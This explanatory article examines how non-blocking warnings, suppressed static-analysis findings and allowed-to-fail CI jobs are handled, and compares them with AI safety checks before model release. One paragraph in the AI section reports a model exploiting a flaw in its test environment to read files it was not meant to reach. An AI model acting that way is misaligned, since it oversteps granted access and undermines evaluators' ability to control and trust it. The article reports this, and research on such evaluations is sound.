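# What happens to non-blocking warnings in software release pipelines and AI safety checks

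## What is a non-blocking warning, and where do such warnings appear before a release?

A non-blocking warning, or advisory warning, flags a possible problem without stopping the build, merge or release. Software teams get these warnings from compilers, tools that scan code for likely faults, and automated tests. If a gate, or blocking check, fails, the work stops until somebody fixes the problem or overrides the check. An override, or waiver, is a recorded decision to go ahead despite a failed check. Companies that develop large AI models also run checks before releasing one. Some results can hold the model back, while others only go into a published document.

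Whether a finding blocks a release often depends more on a setting than on how serious the problem is. The same finding can stop a release in one project and appear only as a line of text in another.

### A code change on its way to users

A developer might add two lines to a C program that runs on a company's servers. The first reserves 13 bytes of memory. The second writes "a = 5, b = 7" and a line break there, filling in the two numbers while the program runs. Even with single-digit numbers, the text and line break take up all 13 bytes. C then adds one more byte to mark the end, so the program writes past the reserved space. Overflows like this can corrupt neighbouring data or give an attacker a way in. The example comes from GCC's *Options to Request or Suppress Warnings*, part of the manual for a widely used compiler.

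The compiler, which translates source code into a program the computer can run, is the first tool to examine the change. If the code breaks the rules of the language, the compiler issues an error and produces no program. GCC defines warnings as messages about code that is "not inherently erroneous" but is risky or suggests a mistake, such as the overflow. When code triggers a warning, GCC still builds the program. It prints the warning only if the project has switched on the right group of warnings, for example with the option `-Wall`. The project can also use `-Werror` to turn every warning into an error, which stops the build, or `-w` to silence them all.

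Static analysis is the automatic examination of program code for likely faults without running it. Dedicated tools look for much more than a compiler does, such as tests that never run, but they also make mistakes. A false positive is a warning about a problem that does not exist. Google's guide to static analysis also defines an effective false positive as a warning, true or not, on which the developer who saw it took no positive action. This includes a correct warning that the developer misunderstands and does not act on, but not a mistaken warning that leads the developer to rewrite the line because the new version reads better. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* uses the same definition as a rule for deciding which checks to show, on the grounds that developers, not toolmakers, determine how many false alarms a tool seems to raise.

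Analysis tools often reduce their findings to a pass or a fail. Sonar's *Understanding quality gates* describes how a popular commercial product does this. The product calls its set of conditions a quality gate, and each condition consists of a metric, a comparison and a value. For instance, a project fails if it has more than zero "blocker" issues. The value is a threshold, a result fixed in advance that triggers a stated action. A quality gate is a gate in the sense used here only if the team uses a failed result to block a merge or fail its automated tests. Otherwise, the failure is an advisory warning.

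Sonar's recommended conditions apply only to new code: no new issues, tests that cover at least 80% of the new lines, and at most 3% duplication. Other tools get a similar effect by comparing results with a baseline, a stored list of existing warnings, and reporting only the new ones. The software library in Docs.rs' *sarif_rust 0.3.0*, which handles a common file format for analysis results, can label a result as new or unchanged from the baseline. If the 13-byte mistake had been in the program before the team adopted the tool, a baseline would hide the warning about it from the developer.

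A developer can also suppress a single warning with a comment or setting that tells the tool to stop reporting it. In Sonar's *Step-by-step guide*, a user with the right permissions marks an issue as "False Positive" or "Accept", which removes it from the metrics and can let the quality gate pass with the source code unchanged. If the gate was blocking the merge, this amounts to an override.

The next stage is code review, in which a colleague reads the change before it joins the shared code base. On GitHub, where many teams keep their code, a proposed change is called a pull request. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, administrators can require a set number of approvals, and the resolution of every comment, before a pull request is merged. At Google, static-analysis warnings appear during review in grey boxes beside the code. They are formally advisory, and the developer who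 wrote the change can ignore them. But reviewers can click a "Please fix" button on a warning, and they usually withhold approval until the developer has dealt with all comments, including automated ones. An advisory warning can therefore still delay a merge. Google uses presubmit checks, which block the change outright, for problems it does not want to leave to this process.

Continuous integration (CI) automatically builds and tests each change to a shared code base. GitHub lets a project mark certain CI checks as required, and collaborators cannot merge a change until those checks are successful, skipped or neutral. Other checks only display their result. By default, administrators can merge even when a required check has failed, but a project can remove this exemption.

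Many CI systems also let teams mark a job as allowed to fail, so that its failure does not make the overall result a fail. Teams may use this setting for a new check that they do not yet trust, or for a flaky test, one that passes and fails on the same code. GitLab, another host for shared code, gives an example with two test jobs that run before a deployment. The deployment does not start if the ordinary job fails, but it can go ahead if only the job that is allowed to fail does so. GitLab puts an orange mark on the failed job but marks the commit, the saved change, as passed with no warnings, so somebody who checks only the commit would not learn of the failure.

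Most GitLab jobs are blocking unless the team configures them otherwise. The CI templates for Drupal, a system for building websites, have the opposite default. According to Drupal's *Validation jobs*, every code-validation job is allowed to fail, and a failure shows amber instead of red. Contributors may not notice the difference between blocking and non-blocking jobs, even when a project clearly separates them. In a 2024 Kubernetes mailing-list thread, *proposal to add a kubeadm PR blocking test job for k/k*, one participant remarked that people who submit changes do not distinguish between required and non-required jobs when they fail.

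Suppose that no test catches the stray byte, the change is merged, and the team now has to decide whether to release. Several times a day, the developers of OpenShift, a platform for running applications across many servers, bundle all recently merged changes into a candidate release and run two groups of jobs on it. "Blocking" jobs must succeed or the team does not accept the candidate, while "informing" jobs only report their results. Some informing jobs are being tried out as possible blocking jobs. A job needs a success rate of at least 70% to become informing, and after at least two sprints (short, fixed work periods) its owners may ask to make it blocking. Under OpenShift's rules, teams should remove a job from the informing group if it has stayed there for two releases without becoming blocking. Kubernetes also keeps separate lists of release-blocking and release-informing tests, and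 Elder (2025), in *Updating release blocking & informing alpha/beta coverage*, proposed a general revision of both lists for features still in development.

After a program is released, warnings come from monitoring. Google's *Introduction* to its methods for running large services allows three kinds of monitoring output. An alert requires someone to act immediately, a ticket requires someone to act within days, and a log entry needs no attention unless something else prompts someone to read it. None of these can stop a release that has already happened, but a team can release to a few users at a time and roll the change back if problems appear.

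A measurement taken after one release can block the next, as *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) describes. A service that promises 99.9% availability has an error budget of 0.1%, so if it handles one million requests in four weeks, it may fail 1,000 of them. When failures exceed that budget, the team halts all releases except security fixes and highest-priority repairs until the service meets its target again. If people disagree about the calculation or the required response, the chief technology officer decides. If the overflow in the example crashed the server often enough to exceed the budget, this policy would block the developer's next change, although the change that caused the overflow would already have been released.

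### An AI model on its way to users

An AI model passes through similar stages, though people do more of the work that software does in a CI system. Developers publish a system card or model card with a model to report its tests and known risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes these stages for one model, which the company released in September 2026 in two versions with different safeguards.

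The first stage is training, in which the developer has the model learn from a very large body of text and then trains it further to behave as an assistant. Along the way, Anthropic saves snapshots and keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards so testers can see what the model can do unrestrained. Most results in the card come from the final snapshots.

Safety evaluations test whether a model behaves harmfully or has a dangerous ability. Many are automated, with one program sending the model a large set of requests and another scoring the answers. On one such set, which consisted of harmful requests made in a single message, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Anthropic reported this, noted that the safety instructions on its claude.ai site improved the model's handling of such requests, and released the model. The score was an advisory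 signal, much like GCC's message about the 13 bytes.

Developers set thresholds for some measurements in their safety frameworks. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic asks whether a model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon (CB-1), or could replace the rare experts needed to make a new one (CB-2). It uses both automated tests and tests run by people to decide. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Fable 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and released it with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor. Such a threshold can require safeguards or restricted access without forbidding release. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) similarly reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra met the company's "Critical" standard for hacking ability. OpenAI planned to release the model but at first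 limit advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers.

Sonar's product automatically returns a fail when a number exceeds the limit, whereas an AI developer usually has to decide what the number means. Anthropic also tested whether the helpful-only model could run an online influence campaign, and the score fell within the range associated with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. The company judged the result inconclusive because the test used simulated people as targets and appeared to be saturated (too easy to distinguish one strong model from another). That may well be right, but it means the threshold could not trigger anything until someone at the company had interpreted the score.

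Experts do some of the testing by hand, including red teaming, in which they try to make the model misbehave. Anthropic ran most evaluations itself but gave outside evaluators versions of the model with and without training against harmful behaviour. The outside evaluators' findings contribute to Anthropic's risk judgements and launch decision, but these evaluators have less power than a required reviewer on GitHub, whose missing approval blocks a merge. One outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have been able to reach. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity and included it in the card.

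The developer makes the release decision, and the card comes out with the model. OpenAI, for example, promised to publish the details of Astra's safety testing at launch. Outside readers therefore first see most of the measurements too late to affect that release, although they can still affect what the company does next. After launch, some controls do block on a smaller scale, such as Fable 5.1's safeguards, which stop individual exchanges about dangerous subjects. OpenAI also added automated monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all outside use of Astra in which the model operates tools.

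### How to tell whether anyone acted on a warning

Researchers who study software warnings mostly rely on records of the code and the tools' output. They commonly use three measures, each of which leaves something out.

The fix rate is the share of reported warnings that developers resolve, and it depends heavily on which warnings are counted in the total. If a tool reports 100 warnings and developers open 40 and fix 10, the fix rate is 10% of the warnings reported but 25% of those opened. The number of fixes can also be wrong, because researchers usually infer a fix when a warning disappears, and warnings also disappear when somebody deletes the file, rewrites the function for an unrelated reason or switches off the rule. Old warnings can also be mistaken for new ones, as sometimes happened in an early system at Google.

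A deliberate response doesn't always remove the fault either. If the developer in the example enlarges the memory from 13 bytes to 14, GCC's warning goes away at its normal setting. But two large negative numbers would need 34 bytes, so the overflow remains even though the warning is recorded as fixed. Developers also sometimes change correct code to satisfy a false alarm. A fix rate based on the shared code base leaves out every warning that a developer dealt with before anyone else saw the code. The Google engineers call a related distortion the "survivor effect". By the time code enters the shared base, testing and review have already removed many of the serious errors, so the remaining warnings tend to concern lesser ones.

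Time to fix is the interval between a warning's appearance and its removal. Unlike the fix rate, it distinguishes a prompt fix from one made years later as a by-product of other work. However, the average leaves out warnings that nobody fixes. If developers fix one warning after a day and another after three days but leave eight more open for years, the average is two days, which makes a neglectful team look quick. Researchers can correct for this with survival analysis, a method from medicine that also counts patients who are still alive when a study ends. Time to fix can also miss the real age of a fault, because when a team runs a new tool on old code, thousands of warnings appear on the same day, though some of the faults may be ten years old.

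Counting suppressions, unlike the other measures, gives evidence that someone saw a warning and decided not to change the code. It does not show whether the decision was sound, because the comment can look the same whether the developer suppressed a false positive, a real but harmless fault, or a serious fault just before a deadline. Many ignored warnings leave no suppression comment. For example, broad settings such as GCC's `-w` hide every warning without recording which ones. Google once let individual reviewers hide results from tools they disliked. When it removed the option, it immediately received complaints, which led its engineers to faults in the tools that the private settings had concealed.

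These measures are even harder to apply to AI models, because a safety score belongs to a whole model and there is no line of code to check for a later change. If the next model scores better, the developer may have worked on the problem, or a general change in training may have caused the improvement. If the developer retires a saturated test, the bad result stops appearing, as a compiler warning does when somebody deletes the file.

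## How many compiler and static-analysis warnings are ever fixed?

Published fix rates for static-analysis warnings range from below 1% to almost 50%. The highest rates come from projects whose developers watch the tool's reports, but the typical project in that group fixed only about one warning in three. Much of the variation comes from how researchers count. There is much less evidence on compiler warnings.

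### Coverity in five open-source projects

*How Do Developers Act on Static Analysis Alerts?* (Imtiaz, Murphy and Williams, 2019) studied Coverity, a commercial static-analysis tool that is free for open-source projects. The study covered five large projects that had used Coverity for at least five years: the Linux kernel, the Firefox browser, the file-sharing system Samba, the home media program Kodi, and oVirt-engine, which manages virtual servers. oVirt-engine is written in Java and the others in C or C++. People from all five projects confirmed that they monitored Coverity's reports.

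Coverity records when each warning first and last appeared, and labels a warning "Fixed" once it stops appearing, whatever the reason. The researchers therefore compared these records with each project's history of code changes. They counted a warning as "actionable" only if somebody had changed the affected file between the last scan that showed the warning and the first that did not, and had done something other than delete the file or add a suppression comment.

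The cleaned data contained 39,495 warnings. The share that was actionable, meaning the study could match the warning's disappearance to a code change, ranged from 27.4% in Samba to 49.5% in Kodi, with a median of 36.7%. Coverity's own label would have suggested much higher shares. In Samba, 73.0% of the warnings had disappeared, but the study could match only 27.4% to a code change and could not establish how most of the others disappeared.

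This method misses fixes made by editing another file, and it can wrongly count a fix when a developer edits the right file at the right moment for an unrelated reason. One of the researchers checked 25 apparent fixes from each project. The developer's description of the change confirmed the fix in 91 of the 125 cases and did not mention the warning in the other 34.

The median fix changed only four lines of the affected file, but the median wait before a fix was 96 days. Both figures are medians of five project medians, and the median wait ranged from 36 days in Kodi to 245 in Linux. In Firefox and oVirt-engine, larger fixes tended to come after longer waits on every measure of size tested, but the correlations were at most moderate.

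Coverity also rates the impact of each kind of warning as high, medium or low, and the researchers expected developers to deal with high-impact ones first. Only Kodi's developers clearly did so, with a median wait of 2 days for high-impact warnings and 416 days for low-impact ones. The other four projects showed no significant correlation between impact and waiting time. Developers in Linux, Firefox and Kodi moved faster on warnings they had marked as bugs themselves, which suggests they trusted their own judgement of severity more than Coverity's.

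### Studies that found lower rates

Ten years earlier, Guo and Engler (2009), in *Linux Kernel Developer Responses to Static Analysis Bug Reports*, had also followed Coverity's warnings about Linux. They looked up what developers had recorded in Coverity's database about 2,125 reports from scans between February 2006 and December 2007. Developers had triaged 61% of the reports, marking each as a true bug, a false positive or "unsure". They had confirmed and fixed only 8% of the triaged reports, which is roughly 100 reports, or 5% of the 2,125.

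Of the reports they triaged within a year, developers marked about a third as true bugs, several times the share they fixed. Guo and Engler suggest that some developers may have deliberately left known errors in place to mark suspect code that needed a proper audit.

Imtiaz and colleagues also summarise several studies of Java programs. *Which Warnings Should I Fix First?* (Kim and Ernst, 2007) ran three tools on three programs and found that bug-fixing changes removed only 6% to 9% of the warnings. *Mining Fix Patterns for FindBugs Violations* (Liu and colleagues, 2018) ran FindBugs over the history of 730 projects and found that developers had fixed less than 1% of its warnings. *Are Static Analysis Violations Really Fixed?* (Marcilio and colleagues, 2019) instead studied teams that used a tool themselves, in 246 open-source and two government projects that ran SonarQube, the Sonar product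 with the quality gates. On average, developers fixed 13% of the warnings, with a median time to fix of about 19 days.

The rate is also low in data that researchers have assembled to train software to predict which warnings matter. *Pre-trained Model-based Actionable Warning Identification* (2024) uses 10,140 warnings from SpotBugs, the successor to FindBugs, in ten Java projects. In this dataset, 474 of the warnings, or 4.7%, count as actionable.

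| Study | Tool and projects | What counts as action | Share of warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | FindBugs, 730 Java projects | Developers fixed the warning | Below 1% |
| *Pre-trained Model-based Actionable Warning Identification* | SpotBugs, 10 Java projects | Warning closed, and researchers judged it actionable | 4.7% |
| Guo and Engler | Coverity, Linux | Developers confirmed and fixed a bug | About 5% |
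| Kim and Ernst | Three tools, three Java programs | A bug-fixing change removed the warning | 6% to 9% |
| Marcilio and colleagues | SonarQube, 248 Java projects | SonarQube's records show a fix | 13% |
| Imtiaz and colleagues | Coverity, five projects | Somebody changed the file as the warning disappeared | 27.4% to 49.5% |

### Why the rates differ so much

Suppose a tool reports 1,000 warnings in one project over three years. Developers remove 350 by editing the code, 70 in changes they describe as bug fixes and 280 during other work. Another 250 disappear because somebody deletes a file or a new version of the tool drops a rule. Developers dismiss 150 as false positives or as deliberate choices. The remaining 250 are still open, 50 only a few weeks old.

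Kim and Ernst's method divides the 70 warnings removed by bug fixes by all 1,000 warnings, for a fix rate of 7%. The method of Imtiaz and colleagues counts all 350 removed warnings and excludes the 50 recent ones as too new to judge, so the same work by developers gives a rate of 350 out of 950, or 37%. I chose these numbers to resemble the published results, so they show that the difference in counting methods could explain the whole gap between the two studies, but don't prove that it does.

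Linux appears in both Coverity studies, with a rate of about 5% in Guo and Engler's and 36.7% in Imtiaz and colleagues'. Guo and Engler relied on what developers recorded in Coverity's database, and developers often fix a fault without recording it there. In the later data, Linux developers had marked only 3.6% of the warnings as bugs, but the code's history suggests they had fixed ten times as many. If Imtiaz and colleagues had counted only the marked warnings, their rate would have been lower than Guo and Engler's.

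Kim and Ernst's narrower definition has a different weakness, because a bug fix can remove a warning by accident. *A Comprehensive Study on Quality Assurance Tools for Java* (2023) inspected 50 warnings on code that contained known bugs. In 37 cases the warning was about something like useless parentheses or an unused import, and disappeared only because the fix happened to remove or rewrite that code.

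The measured fix rate also depends on how researchers clean their data. On 6 November 2016, a scan of Linux produced 18,016 "parse error" warnings, all of which were gone by the next scan that day. Imtiaz and colleagues suspected a faulty configuration and left them out. If they had counted these warnings as unfixed, the rate for Linux would have been about 17.5% instead of 36.7%.

Several of the lowest rates come from researchers who ran a tool on projects whose developers may never have used it, and so may never have seen the warnings. *A Large-Scale Collection Of (Non-)Actionable Static Code Analysis Reports* (2025) treats every warning that developers left alone as non-actionable, whatever the reason. The researchers accept that some developers may not have known about the warnings, but argue that such warnings still add to alert fatigue. This labelling may be reasonable for training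 a filter, but such data cannot show how often developers ignore warnings they have seen.

Use of the tool does not fully explain fix rates, because the SonarQube teams in Marcilio's study fixed only 13% of warnings. Imtiaz and colleagues point to what each tool looks for. Coverity concentrates on security and reliability, whereas SonarQube also reports minor issues and "code smells", which are signs of poor design that need not cause a failure. Even within one tool, fix rates vary widely by kind of warning. In oVirt-engine, developers fixed 90.9% of the warnings about bad casts (treating data as the wrong type) but only 1.6% of the 494 warnings about useless calls. Switching off the useless-call check would have raised the project's fix rate from 31% to about 37% with no extra fixes. Google's in-house checks, which must meet a strict standard for usefulness, have a fix rate of about 95%,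 according to a figure cited by Imtiaz and colleagues.

Severity can matter through the choice of checks, even if developers do not work through a tool's warnings in order of severity. Guo and Engler found that the kind of fault was the best predictor of whether Linux developers would look at a report. The developers triaged 86% of reports about reading uninitialised values, but 38% of those about unsafe use of negative return values. Reading an uninitialised value can make a program behave unpredictably, while developers often have to read several functions to tell whether a reported fault with a negative return value is real.

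The length of the study also affects how many fixes it records. Developers had only weeks to fix the problems reported in Guo and Engler's last scans, while the later study followed Linux for almost seven years. To allow for this, Imtiaz and colleagues excluded open warnings younger than the project's median time to fix and counted older ones as unactionable. The 2024 SpotBugs data follows a similar rule. But half of all fixed warnings take longer than the median, so both methods count as unactionable some warnings that developers would later have fixed. In Linux, for example, a warning that had been open for 250 days counted as unactionable, although about half of the fixes took at least 245 days.

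Tracking reports for longer may not reveal many more fixes, however. Linux developers marked 11% of the reports they triaged after more than a year as true bugs and 54% as unsure, compared with 33% and 17% of those they triaged sooner. One developer told Guo and Engler that a maintainer who does not act on a report quickly has probably forgotten it for good.

### Compiler warnings

None of these rates covers ordinary compiler warnings. Coverity stores a history of each warning, but a compiler just prints its warnings with each build, so researchers need saved output from many builds to see which ones disappeared. In *The Unexplored Terrain of Compiler Warnings*, Kudrjavets, Kumar and colleagues (2022) drew on their experience in the software industry and found little research to compare it with. They give no fix rate, but they ask researchers to establish basic measurements, such as warnings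 per file and suppressions per thousand lines of code.

They describe practices that range from silencing every warning to tolerating none, and they rarely see projects that turn warnings into errors. A large code base can have tens of thousands of warnings to examine. They found only one paper on whether files with more compiler warnings also contain more defects. It reported that they do, but it used a 2006 version of GCC and limited data. *The Impact of Compiler Warnings on Code Quality in C++ Projects* has since examined whether warning settings are associated with better code, using 127 projects.

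Researchers can measure fixes in automated builds because CI systems save the compiler's output. *What Warnings Do Engineers Really Fix?* (2023) proposes mining these logs to find which warnings engineers fix, which they continually ignore, and how long each category takes to fix. *A large-scale empirical study of configurations, errors, and warnings for compilation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also studies compilation in CI.

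The share of warnings that get fixed will depend heavily on which warnings a project switches on. *RSE of a Quantum Transport Code and its Effects* (2026) describes a physics program whose developers fixed the compiler warnings in their C++ code. For their Fortran code, they enabled warnings selectively because GCC's `-Wall` option produced so many. A fix rate would not count the warnings they left off.

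The same developers advise teams to fix all compiler warnings immediately. For a project with a backlog, they suggest counting the warnings each compiler option produces and starting with the rarest kinds. This is a sensible way to eliminate whole categories, but it may not raise the overall fix rate much. In the Coverity data, about 20% of the kinds of warning accounted for 80% of the total. If compiler warnings cluster in the same way, a team could eliminate four-fifths of the kinds and still have 80% of its warnings left.

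### Warnings that developers suppress

Suppression comments account for a small part of the warnings that developers leave unfixed. In the five Coverity projects, they removed less than 1% of warnings, and Kodi had none. Developers more often dismissed a warning in Coverity's database as a false positive or intentional. They did this for about 4% of the warnings in Samba and 51% in oVirt-engine. In Linux, more than a quarter of all warnings were still open when the study ended.

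*An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) searched 46 popular Python projects that use the analysis tool Pylint. It found 7,357 comments that suppress warnings in about 6.7 million lines of code, or 1.1 per thousand lines. One project, Salt, contains 3,200 of them, and 14 projects contain none. A project without these comments may still hide warnings, because 26 of the 46 filter them out in settings files, which the study did not count.

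*Quieting the Static* (Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis, 2023) examined 1,425 Java projects that use FindBugs or SpotBugs. It found suppressions in the settings files of 168 projects and in the code of 91, with 20 projects using both, so most projects had neither.

The two groups seem to disagree about why developers suppress warnings, but they also categorised the reasons differently. Hu and colleagues found that false positives were the most common reason, at 34.4%. Liargkovas and colleagues gave that reason for 5% of a sample from settings files and 4% of a sample from the code. They put 40% of the first sample and 34% of the second in a separate category, "wrong tool assumption", for cases where the tool correctly recognised a pattern but its reasoning did not apply, or where the suggested fix was not worth the effort. For example, FindBugs warns about a Java class that defines its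 own equality test without a matching hash code (a number used to look objects up quickly), but in some classes this does not matter.

Hu and colleagues probably counted some such cases as false positives, including warnings from a tool that handled a testing framework incorrectly. Adding the two categories in the Java study gives 45% and 38%, neither of which is below their figure. Their sample also mixes open-source Python projects with student work in Java and JavaScript, and a fault in how one tool processed JavaScript produced 51 of the 158 false positives. Of the 206 suppressed warnings in the Python projects, 63 were false positives and 100 reflected developers' own decisions, mostly to keep their own coding conventions.

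False positives are therefore a minor reason for suppressing warnings only if the term is defined strictly, but many suppressed warnings are correct. Liargkovas and colleagues classed 27% of the settings-file sample and 34% of the code sample as technical debt, meaning real problems that developers had put off. They inferred these reasons mainly by reading the code, so the shares depend on their judgement.

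Hu and colleagues followed ten of the Python projects over time and found that the number of suppression comments generally rose. It sometimes fell sharply, but not always because developers had fixed the warnings. In one project, it dropped from 530 to 230 when developers deleted 199 files in a single change. Many comments lasted less than a year, but some from 2015 in the project yapf were still there in 2023.

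In the latest version of these ten projects, 952 of 1,873 suppressions, or 50.8%, did not hide any warning. The share ranged from 3 of 104 in kedro to 136 of 138 in yapf. A suppression can become useless when a developer fixes the code and forgets to remove it. Another cause was that Pylint's developers renamed a rule, and projects that kept the old name accounted for 99 of the useless suppressions. Other suppressions hide several warnings each, up to 24 in this data, so the number of suppressions is a poor guide to the number of hidden warnings.

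A suppression comment can also hide warnings that did not exist when the developer wrote it. Hu and colleagues checked 1,537 suppression histories and found 59 cases in which this may have happened unintentionally, affecting at least 184 warnings. In one file, a comment on line 15 at first hid three warnings about one attribute. It later hid 56 more about a different attribute, all at least 264 lines further down. In 36 of the 59 cases, one person added the comment and another made the change that triggered the new warnings. The two changes were about 231 days apart on average. Six of the comments had been useless for a time before they began to hide new warnings.

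## What happens to automated checks that are allowed to fail?

A failed CI job is harder to overlook than a compiler warning, because the CI system puts a red mark next to the change. Teams still leave many failures unfixed. *Noise and Heterogeneity in Historical Build Data* (Gallaba, Macho and colleagues, 2018) studied Travis CI, a service that builds and tests code hosted on GitHub, and found that 12% of passing builds contained a failed job that the project had chosen not to count. Failures that do count can also last for weeks or months.

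Suppose a project's nightly security scan breaks and nobody repairs it. The team may have marked the scan as allowed to fail, so the overall result stays green because somebody chose to ignore the failure. The result may instead turn red every night, but nobody notices because the notifications go to someone who has left the project. Or the script that launches the scan may discard its error, so the CI system shows a success. These three cases leave different records, and no single study covers them all.

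### Marking a job as allowed to fail

To allow a job to fail in GitLab, a team adds the line `allow_failure: true` to the job's entry in the project's CI configuration file. Travis CI has a similar setting. Travis splits a build into jobs, often one for each environment the project supports, such as a particular combination of Ruby and Java versions. A team trying a new version of Ruby can allow the jobs for that version to fail, see which problems remain, and make those jobs required once they pass.

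Vassallo, Proksch and colleagues (2020), in *Configuration Smells in Continuous Delivery Pipelines*, call this pattern "fake success" and treat it as bad practice, on the principle that every job should be able to fail the build. Their tool, CD-Linter, found it in the GitLab configuration files of 282 open-source projects, or 5.4% of those they could analyse. The true share is probably higher, because they set CD-Linter to skip security-testing jobs, which GitLab's templates allow to fail by default.

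They also reported the setting to the maintainers of 27 active projects and followed the responses for six months. Nineteen projects responded. Seven removed the setting, after 31 days on average, and two more agreed it was a problem. Nine rejected the report, though often they accepted the general principle. Some did not want builds to stop because of a non-essential job, such as a check for outdated dependencies, a static-analysis tool, or an external service that fails for unknown reasons. Others had not finished writing the job and planned to make it blocking later. One maintainer was following GitLab's advice on security scans.

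Teams seem less likely to remove the setting when nobody asks them to. *Do developers fix continuous integration smells?* (Yaşa, Ergül and colleagues, 2023) tracked seven such bad practices in eight open-source projects on GitHub Actions, GitHub's own CI service, and found that none of the projects with fake success resolved it. This is consistent with the finding that a message naming the setting led seven of 19 teams to remove it, though both samples are small.

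### Allowed failures in passing builds

Gallaba and colleagues measured how often the setting changes a build's result. They collected 3.7 million jobs from 1,276 open-source projects on Travis CI, selected the 496,240 builds that passed, and looked for failed jobs inside them. They checked the configuration file from the time of each build to confirm that the project had allowed those jobs to fail. At least one job had failed in this way in 59,904 of the passing builds. In the median build of this group, a quarter of the jobs had failed.

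Somebody chose to ignore these failures, but the 12% doesn't measure neglect. A new version of a programming language often breaks a project at first, so a team testing against it expects the job to fail. The figure also counts builds rather than decisions, so one permanently broken job in a busy project can account for hundreds of builds.

How long a project keeps the setting is more informative. rubycas-client, a login library, had the most extreme build in the data. It ran 38 jobs, covering most combinations of eleven Ruby versions and four sets of dependencies. The project allowed 33 of the jobs to fail, and all 33 did, so only five could affect whether the build passed. The developers kept working on the code until the 33 jobs passed, then removed the setting with the comment that "builds should fail on released versions of ruby and rails".

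The spreadsheet project, a library for reading and writing spreadsheet files, had the setting in its first Travis configuration and still had it five years later. Gallaba and colleagues found 23 projects that used it in every build. Those projects had between 31 and 769 builds each, with a median of 151.

When a team allows a job to fail, it decides in advance how to treat every later failure of that job. Build records show that decision but not whether anyone still reads the job's output. *Beyond the YAML File* (Khatami, Brandt and Zaidman, 2026) quotes a reviewer on BOUT-dev, a physics simulation project, who had stopped reading it. The reviewer offered to remove a job that measured how much of the code the tests covered, and wrote, "I have not looked at the results in years."

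Developers also dismiss failures one at a time, after looking at them. Khatami and colleagues found a BOUT-dev reviewer who approved a change with the remark "fedora failure is unrelated", referring to a test on the Fedora version of Linux. *Is this Build Failure Related to my Patch?* (Huang, da Costa and colleagues, 2026) covers 77,354 build failures in seven projects of the Apache Software Foundation, a large open-source organisation. Of these failures, 10,316 (13%) were followed by a comment containing a phrase such as "unrelated" or "not relevant". The median time between the failure and the comment ranged from 2.4 to 8.4 hours, depending on the project. These figures include any time when nobody was working on the problem.

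In one of their examples, a change to the data system Hive failed its tests in January 2016. About 19 hours later, the developers concluded that the change had not caused the failures and said they would commit it. They may well have been right. Huang and colleagues use "unrelated" for genuine failures that the latest change did not cause, so a developer can correctly dismiss a failure even though somebody else still needs to fix the fault behind it.

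### Failures that stay red

Many teams use no special setting and carry on while the build is failing. Gallaba and colleagues call these failures "passively ignored" and looked for them at points in each project's history where developers had started two or more lines of work from the same version of the code. Of the 23,068 builds at such points, 4,136 had failed, and in 3,426 of those cases (83%) the next build failed too.

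The 83% applies only to failures from which developers had continued to build in several directions, so it probably exaggerates how often teams ignore failures in general. A second failure can also mean that someone tried and failed to fix the first. The durations are stronger evidence that teams ignore failures. Breakages lasted seven days on average, 227 projects had one longer than a month, and eight had one longer than a year.

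The longest run of failed builds was in Orbeon Forms, a tool for building web forms, where 485 consecutive builds failed over 423 days. Only about a tenth of the commit messages from that period mention fixing the build or its tests. Shortly before the builds began to pass again, a developer switched off the failing integration and database tests, much as a developer might clear a static-analysis warning by disabling the rule.

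Gallaba and colleagues also compared the logs of builds that used Maven, a build tool for Java, and called a failure "stale" if the project had already had the same one. About two-thirds of the failures they compared were stale. In the typical project, about half were, and in one project 96% were, because the same failure to fetch a dependency recurred in 23 builds. The researchers suggest that developers may stop reacting to failures they have seen before, though the logs cannot show this directly.

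One study combined allowed failures with long runs of red builds to estimate that between one in seven and one in eleven builds has a misleading status. It counted a red build as misleading if the team ignored it for long enough, even if the fault was real. The estimate is therefore a better guide to how closely build status matches developers' behaviour than to how often CI is wrong.

The largest study of persistent failures, *Stuck on Red?* (Talebzadeh Bardsiri, Mens and colleagues, 2026), examined 30.9 million runs of 154,846 GitHub Actions workflows between February and September 2026. A workflow is an automated procedure, such as testing the code or publishing a new version. The study included only runs on each project's main line of code, not tests of proposed changes, so the failures it counted affect the code that everyone shares. About one run in ten failed, and 75.8% of the failing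 runs directly followed another failure of the same workflow.

The study groups these into "failing streaks", unbroken series of failures between two successful runs. About two-thirds of the 710,654 streaks contained a single failure, and the median streak lasted 1.9 hours. However, the 19.5% that lasted more than a day accounted for 91.7% of the total time workflows spent failing, and the 4.5% that lasted more than a week accounted for 67.7%.

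Adding up durations inevitably produces some concentration, because one 30-day streak counts as much as 720 one-hour streaks. The shares still reflect a real split between failures that end almost at once and a small group that persists. The study may understate the second group, because it excludes streaks that began before the period covered by the data or continued after it. Counting the observed part of those streaks raises the 91.7% to 97.6%. A further 6.0% of all workflows failed on every run, although most of these had run only a few times.

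Long failure streaks also occur in active projects. In scheduled workflows, such as nightly ones, developers added new code during 74.4% of the streaks that lasted more than a week. The researchers suggest that these developers may not have known the workflows were failing. GitHub notifies only the person who last edited the schedule, and only if that person has opted in. This is the best evidence that many lasting failures go unnoticed, but it is indirect, since the records do not show who saw the failures. The researchers plan to ask maintainers whether they knew.

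Similar results come from individual tests. According to the summary in *Stuck on Red?*, *Test Alert Snooze* (Shirakawa and colleagues, 2026) found tests that kept failing over several consecutive changes in only four of the 27 Python and Java projects it studied on GitHub Actions, but those tests accounted for 42.9% of all test failures in the study. While a test kept failing, developers' changes were rarely bug fixes.

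In the GitHub Actions data, 41.8% of failure streaks ended without any change to the project, so the end of a streak does not prove that anybody acted. The researchers read the logs of 100 streaks and found that most of those that ended without a change came from a fault in the workflow or its environment, often a network problem or an outside service. Some were probably caused by flaky tests, which give developers a reason to distrust a red result. Waiting or rerunning is a sensible response to a first failure, since the next run on the same code passed 57.7% of the time. After six or more failures in a row, it passed only 3.5% of the time.

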